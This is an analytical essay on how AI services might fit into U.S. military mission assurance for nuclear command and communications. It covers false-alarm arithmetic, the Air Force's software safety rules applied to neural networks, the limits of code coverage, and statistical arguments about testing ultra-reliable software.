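Mission assurance has to cover anything that can stop a computer that nuclear forces rely on, including radiation, floods, worn pumps and intruders. The Department of Defense has a set procedure for this. AI could help with much of it, particularly in the command and communications systems (NC3), but any AI service that people come to depend on is one more thing that can fail.

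### The mission assurance procedure

The Department of Defense's directive 3020.40, *Mission Assurance (MA)* (2016), sets the policy. Its implementing instruction, *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), sets out four processes: identification, assessment, risk management and monitoring. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Assurance* (2026) applies them to Air Force assets. The Air Force document's list of abbreviations has no entry for AI, so a sponsor has to fit an AI service into rules written for all kinds of assets. Directive 3020.40 may not cover weapon acquisition and reliability work.

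Identification starts with the mission owner, the organisation responsible for the mission. In a hypothetical case, the mission is to pass orders to bombers. The owner breaks this down into tasks and then into capabilities, each with a standard and conditions, such as delivering a message within two minutes during a power cut. The organisations that provide each capability then find the assets it needs. An asset can be a person, a building, a server, an application or information such as live weather data. It counts as critical if its loss would cause the mission to fail or seriously degrade it, and one of these conditions holds:

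- no other asset can do the job to the required standard;
- several assets have to work together, and losing any one of them stops or seriously weakens the whole group;
- a substitute exists, but using it would cripple another capability of the same mission;
- a workaround exists, but nobody has tested it in operation.

The Secretary of Defense approves a shorter list of "defense critical assets", whose loss could ruin several strategic missions. The Department of Defense repeats the whole identification process every three years and revalidates the critical assets every year.

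In the assessment, a team compares the threats and hazards at a site with the site's weaknesses. It rates the chance that each critical asset will be unable to do its job as low, moderate, significant or high. DTRA leads the assessments of defense critical assets, and its teams normally collect traffic from the site's networks. The U.S. Air Force stresses that these assessments are not compliance inspections, because a base can follow every rule and still be vulnerable.

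The owners then decide what to do about each risk. They can remediate it by correcting the weakness beforehand (for example, laying a second cable), mitigate it by preparing to respond to a warning or a loss (for example, storing spare parts), or accept it. When the Secretary designates a defense critical asset, every mission owner that relies on it has 90 days to submit a plan for carrying on without it.

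Monitoring is continuous. When a critical Air Force asset stops working properly, the base commander reports how soon the mission will suffer and how long the repair should take. Commands test their arrangements by regularly exercising their continuity and restoration plans, not through a separate testing process.

### What AI could add at each step

The U.S. Air Force wants an inventory, down to individual devices, of the hardware, software and control systems behind its strategic capabilities. Its staff also map the dependencies between assets before each assessment. A language model could propose links for the map based on wiring diagrams, maintenance contracts and network logs. These links might reveal that two seemingly separate message routes rely on the same cooling plant. The model could also update the map every week, whereas the official cycle takes three years.

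If the model misses a link, the map will show two routes as more independent than they are. Technicians can easily test the map during planned maintenance. When they shut down the cooling plant, for example, they can compare what stops with what the map predicted. They will find links that matter only in an emergency, such as a backup generator's fuel supply, only if an exercise forces the site to use them.

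With a map, a conventional program can work out what happens when assets fail together. A mission with 200 assets has 19,900 possible pairs of failures, far more than any command could test in exercises. The program could rank them, and a language model could draft ways to reduce the worst risks. The ranking is probably more valuable than the drafts. No funding stream is tied directly to mission assurance, so a command with a list of five hundred weaknesses might be able to afford only ten repairs and would need to know which matter most.

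Security requirements limit where this analysis can run. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2023) designated the Mission Assurance Risk Management System as the official record of mission assurance information. An AI model could use its contents, but they would be even more useful to an attacker. The Department of Defense requires written approval from a senior official before anyone shares its list of critical assets outside the department, so a sponsor could not send the list to a commercial AI service without that approval.

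The most obvious uses of AI in monitoring are predicting equipment failures and detecting network intrusions. A predictive maintenance model learns from sensor readings taken before earlier breakdowns, such as a slow rise in a transmitter's temperature. An anomaly detector learns from normal readings and raises an alarm when a new one differs too much. It needs no examples of failure, so it suits equipment that rarely fails, but it cannot distinguish dangerous differences from harmless ones.

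False alarms in predictive maintenance can also go unnoticed. If technicians replace every part the model flags, nobody learns which ones would have kept working. Technicians should test the parts they remove so that the programme office knows how many sound ones it is throwing away.

### Fielded systems and officials' hopes

Officials often talk about AI in NC3 as something they want. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, two of whom described possible uses. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force said that AI tools could help plan maintenance, reduce unexpected interruptions and reveal trends in cybersecurity. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces.

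Strategic Command was similarly tentative and evidently did not consider the adoption of AI in nuclear systems complete. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) quotes its 2025 posture statement, which refers to opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture".

There is less public evidence of systems in use. Mishra and Reiner describe failure prediction and anomaly detection as existing uses of AI in NC3, but their examples are an Army laboratory's algorithms and Pathfinder, a system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors so that operators can assess threats faster, which is a warning function, not maintenance. TWZ reports that AI already assists with maintenance and logistics across the Department of Defense, but does not identify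 any of that work as part of NC3. A claim that an NC3 maintenance tool is in service should include the tool's name, its site and the date it entered service.

Neuman's proposal for routing messages is the most ambitious of these ideas, though much of it would not need a learned component. Given the delay and condition of every link, a conventional program can calculate the fastest route and will always give the same answer for the same inputs. The learned component would only have to estimate which links had failed or been compromised. Keeping the two parts separate would make the system easier to check.

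Neuman also said that a person must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and that a human operator will not be able to work out the safest route. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot work out the route cannot check the AI's choice by repeating the work. The operator could still check whether the message arrived if the receiver can acknowledge it, but a submarine trying to stay hidden may not reply.

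Sending copies of a message over several routes would make a wrong choice less serious. If three independent routes each deliver 90% of messages, using all three delivers 99.9%. However, the extra copies add traffic and give others more chances to intercept the message. A sponsor should also ask whether the same system carries messages that cancel an order, since the Air Force's software manual treats a lost withdrawal of consent as a safety problem.

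### The arithmetic of false alarms

In an invented example, a relay station has 200 components and reads a sensor on each one once a minute, which gives 288,000 readings a day. An anomaly detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal readings, so it raises about 288 false alarms a day. If one real fault occurs each day and the detector catches 95% of faults, only about one alarm in 300 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, technicians would spend 48 person-hours a day on false alarms. They would probably start ignoring the alarms.

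The station could raise the threshold for an alarm, wait for three abnormal readings in a row, or confirm each alarm with a different kind of sensor. Each change also makes the detector miss more faults.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per day | Real faults missed per year, out of 365 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal reading | 288 | 18 | 1 in 300 |
| Higher threshold | 29 | 110 | 1 in 42 |
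| Three abnormal readings in a row | 3 | 88 | 1 in 5 |
| Confirmation by a second kind of sensor | 3 | 53 | 1 in 4 |

The table assumes that the higher threshold produces a tenth as many false alarms and catches 70% of faults. It assumes that the second sensor rejects 99% of false alarms and confirms 90% of real alarms. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor gives the best results in the table, but the station has to buy and maintain 200 more sensors.

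The false alarm rate under the rule of three readings depends on whether false readings are independent. If they were, three in a row would occur about once in nine years. But a loose sensor can read high for hours, so the table assumes that one false reading in ten is immediately followed by another. It also assumes that a fifth of real faults last less than three minutes, too short for the rule to detect.

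The station can use different thresholds for different components. The higher threshold may be enough for a component with a tested spare, because a missed fault there does little harm. If a component is a single point of failure, it is reasonable to accept more false alarms in order to catch more faults. A technician can usually settle a doubtful alarm by inspecting the component, an option that leaders facing an early-warning alarm do not have.

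The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection, but intruders, unlike worn pumps, adapt. If an intruder is already in the network when the developer collects examples of normal traffic, the detector may learn to treat the intrusion as normal. Crises are rare, so crisis traffic may look abnormal and set off many false alarms when the staff are busiest. The developer should therefore test the detector on traffic recorded during large exercises.

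If the detector only alerts an analyst, a false alarm wastes time, but if it can block traffic automatically, a false alarm could cut a link that an authorised order needs. A run-time monitor could at least stop the detector from blocking the last working route.

### When the AI service fails

An AI service can become critical without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the relay station adopts an AI service to choose message routes. At first the operators can still choose routes themselves. After a few years, the experienced operators have left, the station has removed the old displays, and the written procedure no longer matches the network. Losing the service could then stop the station's work.

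Under the Department of Defense instruction, a critical asset with a written fallback remains critical until the fallback has been shown in operation to meet the mission's requirements. It also remains critical if the fallback takes people or equipment that another capability of the same mission needs.

Depending on an AI service can make the station much less reliable. Suppose the station works 99.9% of the time without the service, or about 9 hours of downtime a year. If it comes to depend on a service that is available 99.5% of the time, and the two fail independently, downtime rises to about 53 hours. A fallback that works in nine out of ten of the service's outages reduces this to about 13 hours. If the same service also predicts faults and detects intrusions, an outage stops those functions too.

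The fallback could be a fixed list of routes or a simple conventional program instead of a person. These may be the only realistic choices if Neuman is right that future networks will be too complex for an operator to manage. Either would probably be slower than the AI service, which is acceptable if it still meets the mission owner's standard.

A test of operation without the service should show whether staff notice the failure and switch to the fallback before the mission suffers. If the mission can tolerate a 30-minute outage, and staff take 12 minutes to notice it and 10 to switch, they have 8 minutes to spare. A test that begins with an announcement doesn't measure the 12 minutes it takes to notice. In some tests, the service should keep running but give bad routes, since staff may notice that much later than a blank screen.

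Second, the fallback has to last as long as the repair. If restoring the service takes three days, a four-hour exercise is weak evidence that the staff can keep the fallback running through nights and shift changes. An ordinary shift should run the test, without help from the vendor or from people who would have other duties in a crisis.

Third, the station must meet the mission owner's standard throughout and return to the AI service without losing or repeating messages. Evaluators should count failures as well as successes. Even 20 successful switches in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 14%.

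For command procedures, the results can feed into an existing measure. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a released Strategic Command instruction from June 2020, under which the military services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every necessary action in time. The services report their results and methods each year. A sponsor could estimate the same probability with the AI service running and with it switched off. If the estimate meets the requirement only with the AI service running, that service needs the same protection as any other critical asset.

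## Checking a learned component against the software rules

The Air Force's software safety manual, Manual 91-119, almost certainly applies to a learned component in the equipment that tests weapon system parts, but it may never apply to an AI service that helps keep a relay station running.

Suppose technicians connect each critical component to a test set before they install it. The test set takes 16 readings, such as voltages, currents and temperatures, and a small neural network turns them into a score. If the score is above zero, the test set accepts the component. The network has one layer of 32 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every reading by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total on only if it is positive. The network has 577 adjustable numbers, which the developer fixed when training ended.

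The Department of the Air Force normally expects an NSATE for software that checks a critical component before installation, so the department's full set of design rules applies, although it wrote them for conventional code. The verdicts below are unofficial, and the Safety Center could reach different ones.

### Weights as software

The manual covers the weights because the Department of the Air Force counts parameters and data files as software. It would still cover them if they were compiled into the program, because they would then be constants in code that is subject to the same rules. The department also applies its criteria to test equipment.

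The weights are harder to classify. If they are source code, reviewers should be able to understand them. If they are more like the machine instructions a compiler produces, the real source is the training data and the training program, and reviewers should examine those. If they are only constants, the main requirement is to keep them in read-only memory. The manual does not settle which kind of software they are, and several verdicts in the table depend on the answer.

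| Rule | What it protects against | Small network with fixed weights | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers can understand all source code | Mistakes and hidden functions | Fails if the weights count as source | Fails if the weights count as source |
| Requirements trace to code and tests | Missing or unexplained functions | Passes without the protection | Fails, because nobody can list complete requirements |
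| Components that send critical signals have one purpose | Other functions interfering with the signal | Passes | Fails |
| No self-modification | Unreviewed changes in service | Passes | Passes if the weights are fixed |
| Approved languages | A program that differs from one run to the next | Can pass | Can pass, with much more work |
| No unused code | Forgotten or hidden functions | Passes without the protection | Passes without the protection |
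| Full review of outside code | Harmful code from a supplier | Can pass | Usually fails |
| Deterministic execution where a safing command depends on it | A late or missing return to safety | Can pass | Fails as normally run |
| Bit-for-bit rebuild | A delivered program that differs from the reviewed one | Can pass | Impractical |

### Rules that the network can satisfy

The ban on self-modification is the easiest rule to apply. The Department of the Air Force does not allow software to change its own instructions or those of another program, because the software that runs would then differ from what the checkers approved. The network's weights do not change after training, and the developer can store them in memory that the processor cannot write to. The network therefore meets the rule, and the rule provides the intended protection.

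The Department of the Air Force recommends only Ada, C and C++ for new software. It prohibits just-in-time compilation, which translates a program while it runs, because the result can vary. Developers usually train networks in Python with large libraries, some of which compile this way. They can still deliver the finished network in C, as a table of 577 constants and about a page of code that multiplies and adds, while the training program stays in Python. The Department does not certify compilers, and a developer could argue that a training program is a similar tool and should be treated the same way, although it has far more influence on what the product does.

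The C version also makes it easier to meet the rule on outside code. The Department of the Air Force prohibits open-source and commercial software unless the source is available and the developer has reviewed all of it to the level that certification requires. Reviewing a machine-learning library that way would be a huge task, but a page of purpose-written C does not need one. The developer should also train the network from random starting weights, because weights copied from a public model would be outside software and, on the most sensible reading, the source to review would be someone else's training data.

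The single-purpose rule covers the lowest-level components that start or pass on a critical signal, so it does not strictly apply to a test set. The network would satisfy it anyway, because it only produces one score.

The rule on deterministic execution does not strictly apply either, because it covers software that must send a safing command, the critical signal that returns a weapon to a safe state, or cancel a signal when a person withdraws consent. The Department of the Air Force does not want such software to rely on random choices, or on memory and processors that it obtains while running, because it might lock up. The network performs 544 multiplications for every judgement, whatever the readings, so its running time is easier to predict than that of a program with many branches. It could meet the rule if it ran on one processor in a fixed order, but it would also repeat any wrong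 judgement whenever it received the same readings.

### Rules that depend on what counts as source

Checkers read source code to find mistakes that tests miss and functions that nobody asked for. The Department of the Air Force therefore wants all source code, including code generated by another program, to be intelligible and easy to audit. The page of C meets that standard. A reviewer could read the weights in about ten minutes, at one a second, but would still not know which components the test set will reject. If the weights count as source or generated code, the network does not meet the standard. The manual uses "should" here and "shall" for its firmest requirements, so the Safety Center may have some room for judgement. But a good written account of the training would not be enough, because checkers are not allowed to rely on documentation alone.

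A developer could avoid the problem by training a decision tree, a model made of readable questions such as whether a voltage is below 26 volts. Engineers can apply ordinary coverage measures directly to such trees, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018).

The rule on tracing requirements is easier to meet on paper, but a network that meets it lacks most of the protection tracing is meant to provide. The Department of the Air Force has the developer trace each nuclear surety requirement through the design to the lowest unit of code, typically a function, and on to the tests. This exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. In the test set, "reject any component with a supply voltage below 26 volts" traces to the function that runs the network, and so does every other requirement about a component's health. The records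 are complete, but if the voltage test fails, an engineer cannot tell which weights to correct, and retraining may make the network violate other requirements. The Department also wants the requirements to be complete, but engineers who could describe a healthy component completely would have little reason to train a network.

The result of a bit-for-bit rebuild depends on what counts as source. If the weights are the source, the checkers compile the developer's table of weights and get a match, even if somebody altered a weight by hand before delivery. If the source is the training data and the training program, the checkers have to repeat the training and get the same 577 numbers.

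Repeating the training exactly takes some planning, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training involves many additions, and their order may vary from run to run when several processors share the work, so tiny differences can grow into different weights. The developer of a small network can record the random starting numbers, the order of the examples and the exact software versions, then train on a single processor. A match between the retrained and delivered weights would show that the delivered weights came from the reviewed data, though somebody still has to check those data for wrongly labelled readings.

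### Why code coverage fails for neural networks

The Department of the Air Force prohibits unused code and prefers to check for it with statement coverage, a method it calls conclusive. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that a set of tests has 100% statement coverage if it runs every statement in the program at least once. If no test runs a particular statement in ordinary code, either a test is missing or the statement should not be there.

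A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) points out that a single randomly chosen input can therefore easily achieve 100% code coverage. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that engineers cannot realistically apply the existing code coverage criteria to machine learning.

A smaller, invented network shows what the test leaves out. It takes only two readings, vibration and temperature, each on a scale from 0 for normal to 1 for the worst possible. It accepts a component if this score is above zero:

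score = 1 − vibration − temperature + 10 × max(0, vibration + temperature − 1.8)

The last term comes from a neuron that stays at zero until the two readings add up to more than 1.8.

| Vibration | Temperature | Score | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Accept | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.30 | Reject | Yes |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.62 | Reject | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Accept | No |

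Any one of these tests runs the whole formula and gives 100% coverage, yet the network accepts the worst components. The faulty region covers about 0.6% of the possible combinations, so a hundred random tests would miss it slightly more than half the time. With 16 readings, such a region could be far smaller.

If a programmer had written the same fault as a rule, the program would contain a separate statement that accepts components whose readings add up to more than about 1.89. The three tests with correct results would never run that statement, so the coverage tool would report that it had not been run. The network's fault is in its numbers, which a coverage tool does not check.

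Several safety standards also use a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) explains why this does not help much. If the neurons use a smooth function, the program has no branches and one test is again enough. If each neuron branches according to whether its total is positive, the number of on-off combinations doubles with each extra neuron, reaching up to 4.3 billion for the test set's 32 neurons.

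Researchers have therefore proposed measures designed for networks. The earliest, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In the two-reading example, it would help at first by showing a tester that ordinary readings never activate the last term. But a test with both readings at 0.91 activates that term and completes the coverage. The network's answer is correct, so the test passes and the fault remains undetected. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, reports more generally that high neuron coverage is fairly easy to reach and that the measure ignores how strongly neurons respond and how they act together.

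*Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposes four finer criteria, modelled on MC/DC and meant to capture how neurons affect one another. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) questions whether measuring internal structure is useful at all. A programmer writes a condition to describe a situation, such as an overheated part, so tests that cover the conditions also cover the situations. Nobody can assign a meaning to an individual neuron in the same way. The alternative is to divide the possible inputs into groups and cover those. For the test set, this could mean listing temperature ranges, power supplies and component ages, then testing the combinations.

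The sceptics have the better argument when the aim is to find unintended functions. The car industry's software safety standard, ISO 26262, uses coverage for the same purpose. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests keeping the coverage rule for learned models but measuring neuron coverage or an adapted form of MC/DC, with extra tests or a written justification where coverage is too low. A developer could also satisfy this version of the rule with neuron coverage and not find the fault in the example.

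### Retraining and learning in service

Suppose the developer retrains the test set's network every year with new readings. The Department of the Air Force allows only certified configurations into operational use, and each new set of weights is a new configuration. With conventional code, checkers can start from the lines that changed. With the network, a few hundred new examples may shift all 577 weights and change its results for components unrelated to those examples. Yearly retraining is possible under the rules, but each version needs essentially the same verification as the first.

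Learning in service is much harder to reconcile with the software rules. If 30 test sets each adjusted their own weights every day, there would be 10,950 versions after a year, and the checkers would have examined none of them. The rule on certified configurations prevents this, because the weights are software and would no longer match the certified copy after the first day. The ban on self-modification does not clearly prevent it, because the ban refers to a program's "instructions" and a developer could store the weights as variables, which the Department of the Air Force lets software change. A test set could still record readings for the next training run, since that would not change how it judges components.

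### A large language model under the same rules

A sponsor might prefer to give the 16 readings to a language model and ask whether the component is healthy. Even a fairly small language model can have 7 billion weights, and a reviewer reading one weight a second would need about 220 years to read them all.

The larger problem is that the remedies for the small network mostly do not work here. The supplier is unlikely to release all the training data, so the checkers cannot review the source. They also could not realistically repeat the training, which may have used hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks. The model can also write essays and computer code, so it is not a single-purpose component. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can turn this off, but small differences in the order of the arithmetic may still occasionally change the answer. The model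 would probably also run on a general-purpose computer, which the Department of the Air Force accepts in test equipment but not in components that affect critical signals.

The language model, however, does as well as the small network on unused code. Answering a single question can run practically all of its arithmetic code, even though it has about 12 million times as many weights as the small network. Both models get a perfect score for statement coverage, so a sponsor should not offer that score as evidence about either.

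The rules work much better for code written by a language model than for the model itself. If a model writes conventional C code for the test set, the checkers can read the code, trace its requirements and rebuild it. Generated code must meet the same requirements as any other code, and it matters less that nobody understands the model that wrote it.

### Asking for a deviation

The Department of the Air Force advises that a programme office should obtain a deviation if it cannot meet a rule or is unsure whether it complies. Sponsors of learned components will often be unsure. The department's instruction *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended April 2022) sets out the deviation process.

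In the request, the programme manager describes the conflict with the rule, its effect on surety and the compensatory measures, which reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The command that uses the system records whether it supports the request. The Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division then tells the manager to comply, obtain a deviation, or start changing the system or the rule. If a commander approves a deviation that the Safety Center has not endorsed, the system may lose its design certification or never receive it.

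The Department of the Air Force recognises three categories of deviation. A technical deviation achieves essentially the same level of surety by another method and can last indefinitely. A temporary deviation lasts up to 12 months. A permanent deviation leaves in place a vulnerability that would be impossible or too expensive to remove, and the command reviews it every year. Any request to deviate from a design rule must include compensatory measures.

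An office that relies on alternative measures must also produce a probabilistic risk assessment. The Department of the Air Force rates risk by combining the severity of an event, from damage to a weapon up to a full nuclear detonation, with its probability over the system's lifetime, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a trillion. The assessment must show that the overall risk is no worse than "high", which is below "very high", "extreme" and "existential" on the scale.

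If the test set checks 5,000 components over its life, 1 in 1,000 is faulty, and the network accepts 1 in 100 of the faulty ones, the expected number of faulty components accepted is 0.05. As a compensatory measure, the office could add a conventional program that compares each reading with fixed limits. If this program catches 9 in 10 of the faulty components that the network accepts, the expected number falls to 0.005. The assessment would then estimate how likely a faulty component that passes both checks is to contribute to an accident.

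The 1 in 100 figure is the weak point because it comes from tests on known faults and may not hold for a new kind. The 9 in 10 figure needs separate evidence, because the faults that the network misses may be subtle ones that fixed limits also miss.

The Department of the Air Force does not require a deviation for certified equipment that predates a rule, but any modification must meet the current criteria. An office therefore cannot avoid the process by adding the network to an old test set.

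A more serious limitation is that a sponsor doesn't have to request a deviation from a rule that a component passes. The network's sponsor would need a deviation from the rule on unreadable source, but not from the rule on unused code, which the network passes because its full coverage gives a false impression of safety. The Safety Center would have to raise that problem itself, perhaps when it reviews the verification plan.

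### Amending the rules or keeping learned components out

There is a case for amending the manual even if one does not want more AI in nuclear systems. Under the present text, the network would fail for being written in Python but pass the rule on unused code, although unused code matters more to safety. The text also does not define what counts as the source of a set of weights, so two programme offices could submit very different rebuilds and both claim to comply. In the F-35A's certification, much depended on one official's reading of an unclear rule.

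The Department of the Air Force has adapted its rules before to an unusual technology, programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits engineers configure with code. These devices have their own chapter in the manual, with their own languages and a check that the finished configuration matches the design. A chapter on learned components could follow the same pattern.

The Air Force is already rewriting the manual, which also creates an opportunity to comment. A photograph published with Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* dates the drafting meeting to June 2025, so the new edition was already late by July 2026. In the same article, Colonel Andrew Lazar, chief of the Weapons Safety Division, says the best feedback comes from programme offices because they have to apply the guidance. An office that has tried to fit a network into the current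 rules could therefore offer useful comments.

The case for keeping learned components out begins with the fact that nobody can fully predict what the network will do. This is the main reason the network is hard to reconcile with the rules on source and unused code, and better drafting would not change it. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for code coverage, so an amended rule might require a measure that almost any network can satisfy. A rule written for 577 weights might also later admit a model with billions. When the Department of Defense reissued the surety standards, it expected digital technology to make information processing more predictable and reliable but also to introduce new vulnerabilities. A network whose weights nobody can interpret adds to the vulnerabilities without making the system easier to predict.

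A learned component also usually has an alternative. Fixed limits or a small decision tree could do much of the test set's job and meet the existing rules. The sponsor should have to show that the network catches faults these methods miss, because otherwise it adds risk without any benefit.

The Air Force could reasonably clarify the rules without relaxing them. It could state that training data and training programs are the source of a network's weights, that statement coverage is not evidence about a network's behaviour, and that weights may not change in service. These statements would be useful even if the Air Force never certified a learned component.

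Whether a deviation is justified depends on what the network does. A deviation for a small network in a test set seems defensible if a conventional program checks the same readings and technicians can repeat a doubtful test. For software that handles a critical signal, the Safety Center would be right to refuse one until the sponsor provides much stronger evidence than coverage, such as a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour.

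## What testing and mathematical proof can show

Code coverage gives no useful evidence about a neural network, so the sponsor of a learned component needs other evidence. The developer can run the component on many inputs and count the failures, or try to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen. Testing can cover everything the component does, but it supports only modest claims about how rarely the component fails. A proof can rule out a failure completely, but only if someone can describe that failure mathematically.

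### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of its inputs. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a component this bad would pass every test no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

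| Failure probability to support | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, provided the component is left unchanged. If the developer corrects the fault, the result is a new component and testing must start again from zero.

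A component that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing. One with a 90% chance of passing must have a true failure probability of about 1/28 of the limit.

The small network in the test set described earlier performs 544 multiplications per judgement, so an ordinary processor could run it 3 billion times in about an hour, but finding 3 billion realistic inputs is much harder. If the developer has readings from 5,000 real components and the network judges them all correctly, the result supports a failure probability of about 1 in 1,700. If 1 component in 1,000 is faulty, only about five of the 5,000 will be. Five correct rejections are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a network that misses 45% of faulty components. To support a miss rate of 1 in 100, the developer would need 299 faulty components, all correctly rejected.

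### What the count assumes

The derivation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of inputs as real use, and that the tester knows the right answer to each one. All three conditions are difficult to meet for nuclear systems.

A developer who records a sensor once a second for 35 days has about 3 million readings, which could support a failure probability of 1 in a million if each reading captured a different situation. If conditions change only once an hour, the recording contains about 840 different situations and supports a failure probability of only 1 in 280.

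A component can meet an overall failure limit and still fail often in rare crises. Suppose one input in 10 million comes from a crisis, and the component fails on a tenth of those inputs and no others. Its overall failure probability is 1 in 100 million, well within a limit of one in a million, and 3 million representative tests would probably include no crisis. It would be better to set the limit per crisis, as the surety criteria set a separate limit for each accident, but the tester would then need 3 million realistic crises.

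A good result can become out of date if the inputs change after the tests, which is called distribution shift. For example, a new type of sensor might later supply 1% of the inputs. If the component fails on 1 in 1,000 of that sensor's readings, these failures alone occur once in 100,000 inputs. That is ten times the limit of one in a million, however many tests the component passed with the old sensors.

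An input that causes a failure may appear only once in a trillion random tests, but it is almost certain to appear in use if an adversary has found it and can send it. For this kind of failure, a sponsor needs evidence that no such input exists or that nobody can deliver it.

### The 1993 argument

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates for complex software before it enters service. They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing. That observer should give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free operation beforehand, or about 114,000 years.

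Finding and correcting faults during testing does not improve reliability enough. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure increased 3.6-fold while the total testing time increased almost 12-fold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it brings less improvement.

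Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993). Their list of life-critical uses included nuclear-warhead arming. They calculated that if a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would still mean an average wait of 114 years.

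They also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system's probability of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, that probability could be as high as 1 in 100. To find out which figure is closer, testers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which is so rare that they would need as many tests as before. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which is a reason to expect joint failures.

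### Replies to the argument

Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use what they know before the tests begin. They state one belief they can defend, then assume the worst about everything else. For example, they might be 90% confident that a component has no fault that could ever make it fail. The worst assumption about the other 10% is that the component fails slightly more often than the limit allows, because tests are least likely to expose such a small excess.

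If θ is the initial confidence that the component never fails, the remaining doubt after n failure-free tests is (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]. The table shows how many failure-free tests are needed to reduce that doubt to 5% for a limit of one in a billion.

| Initial confidence that the component never fails | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 billion | 93 years |
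| 80% | 1.6 billion | 49 years |
| 90% | 750 million | 24 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The method is sound, but most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief. That belief could come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, without other knowledge, a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Eight successes out of eight would give a 90% chance. But success would have to mean producing a program that never fails, and nobody can confirm that the earlier programs meet that standard either.

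Almost nobody would claim even a 50% chance that a network classifying radar images never makes a mistake. A short conventional program is more likely to be free of faults, which suggests combining the two. Suppose a complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and assessors see a 1 in 100 chance that a much simpler second channel contains any fault. If either channel can keep the system safe, and the assessors' doubts about the two are unrelated, the combined failure probability is about one in a million. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that a suitable architecture reduces the assessors' calculation to simple arithmetic.

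Rare-event simulation reduces the number of tests needed to estimate a very small probability. Suppose a component fails when a sensor's error exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion readings if the errors are normally distributed. Engineers can divide the path to such an error into nine stages, each of which one run in ten completes. They start each new stage from the runs that got furthest in the last one, then multiply the nine fractions. With 1,000 runs at each stage, 9,000 runs could in ideal conditions estimate the one-in-a-billion probability to within about 30%.

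The estimate is accurate only if the simulation models extreme errors correctly. If the real sensor's standard deviation is 20% larger than the engineers assumed, the component fails almost 300 times as often as estimated. The method also needs some sign that a run is getting closer to failure. In the two-reading network from the discussion of coverage, a bad component's score falls as its readings get worse, until the fault suddenly makes it rise. A simulation that followed rising scores would generally move away from the fault.

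Cheap computing has removed some of the 1993 obstacles. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. But the equipment that runs the tests and the program that judges the answers become more important sources of doubt. If the judging program wrongly approves one failure in a thousand, a longer test will not correct it. They also point out that the numerical limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and that they never proposed one limit for all software, although some readers believed they had.

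### Why nuclear safety relies on design

Weapon designers must meet probability limits as low as one in a billion, and they cannot test a complete weapon in thousands of accidents. This helps explain why they prefer to remove hazards and use passive protection. They try to make safety depend on a few simple properties that they can test and explain.

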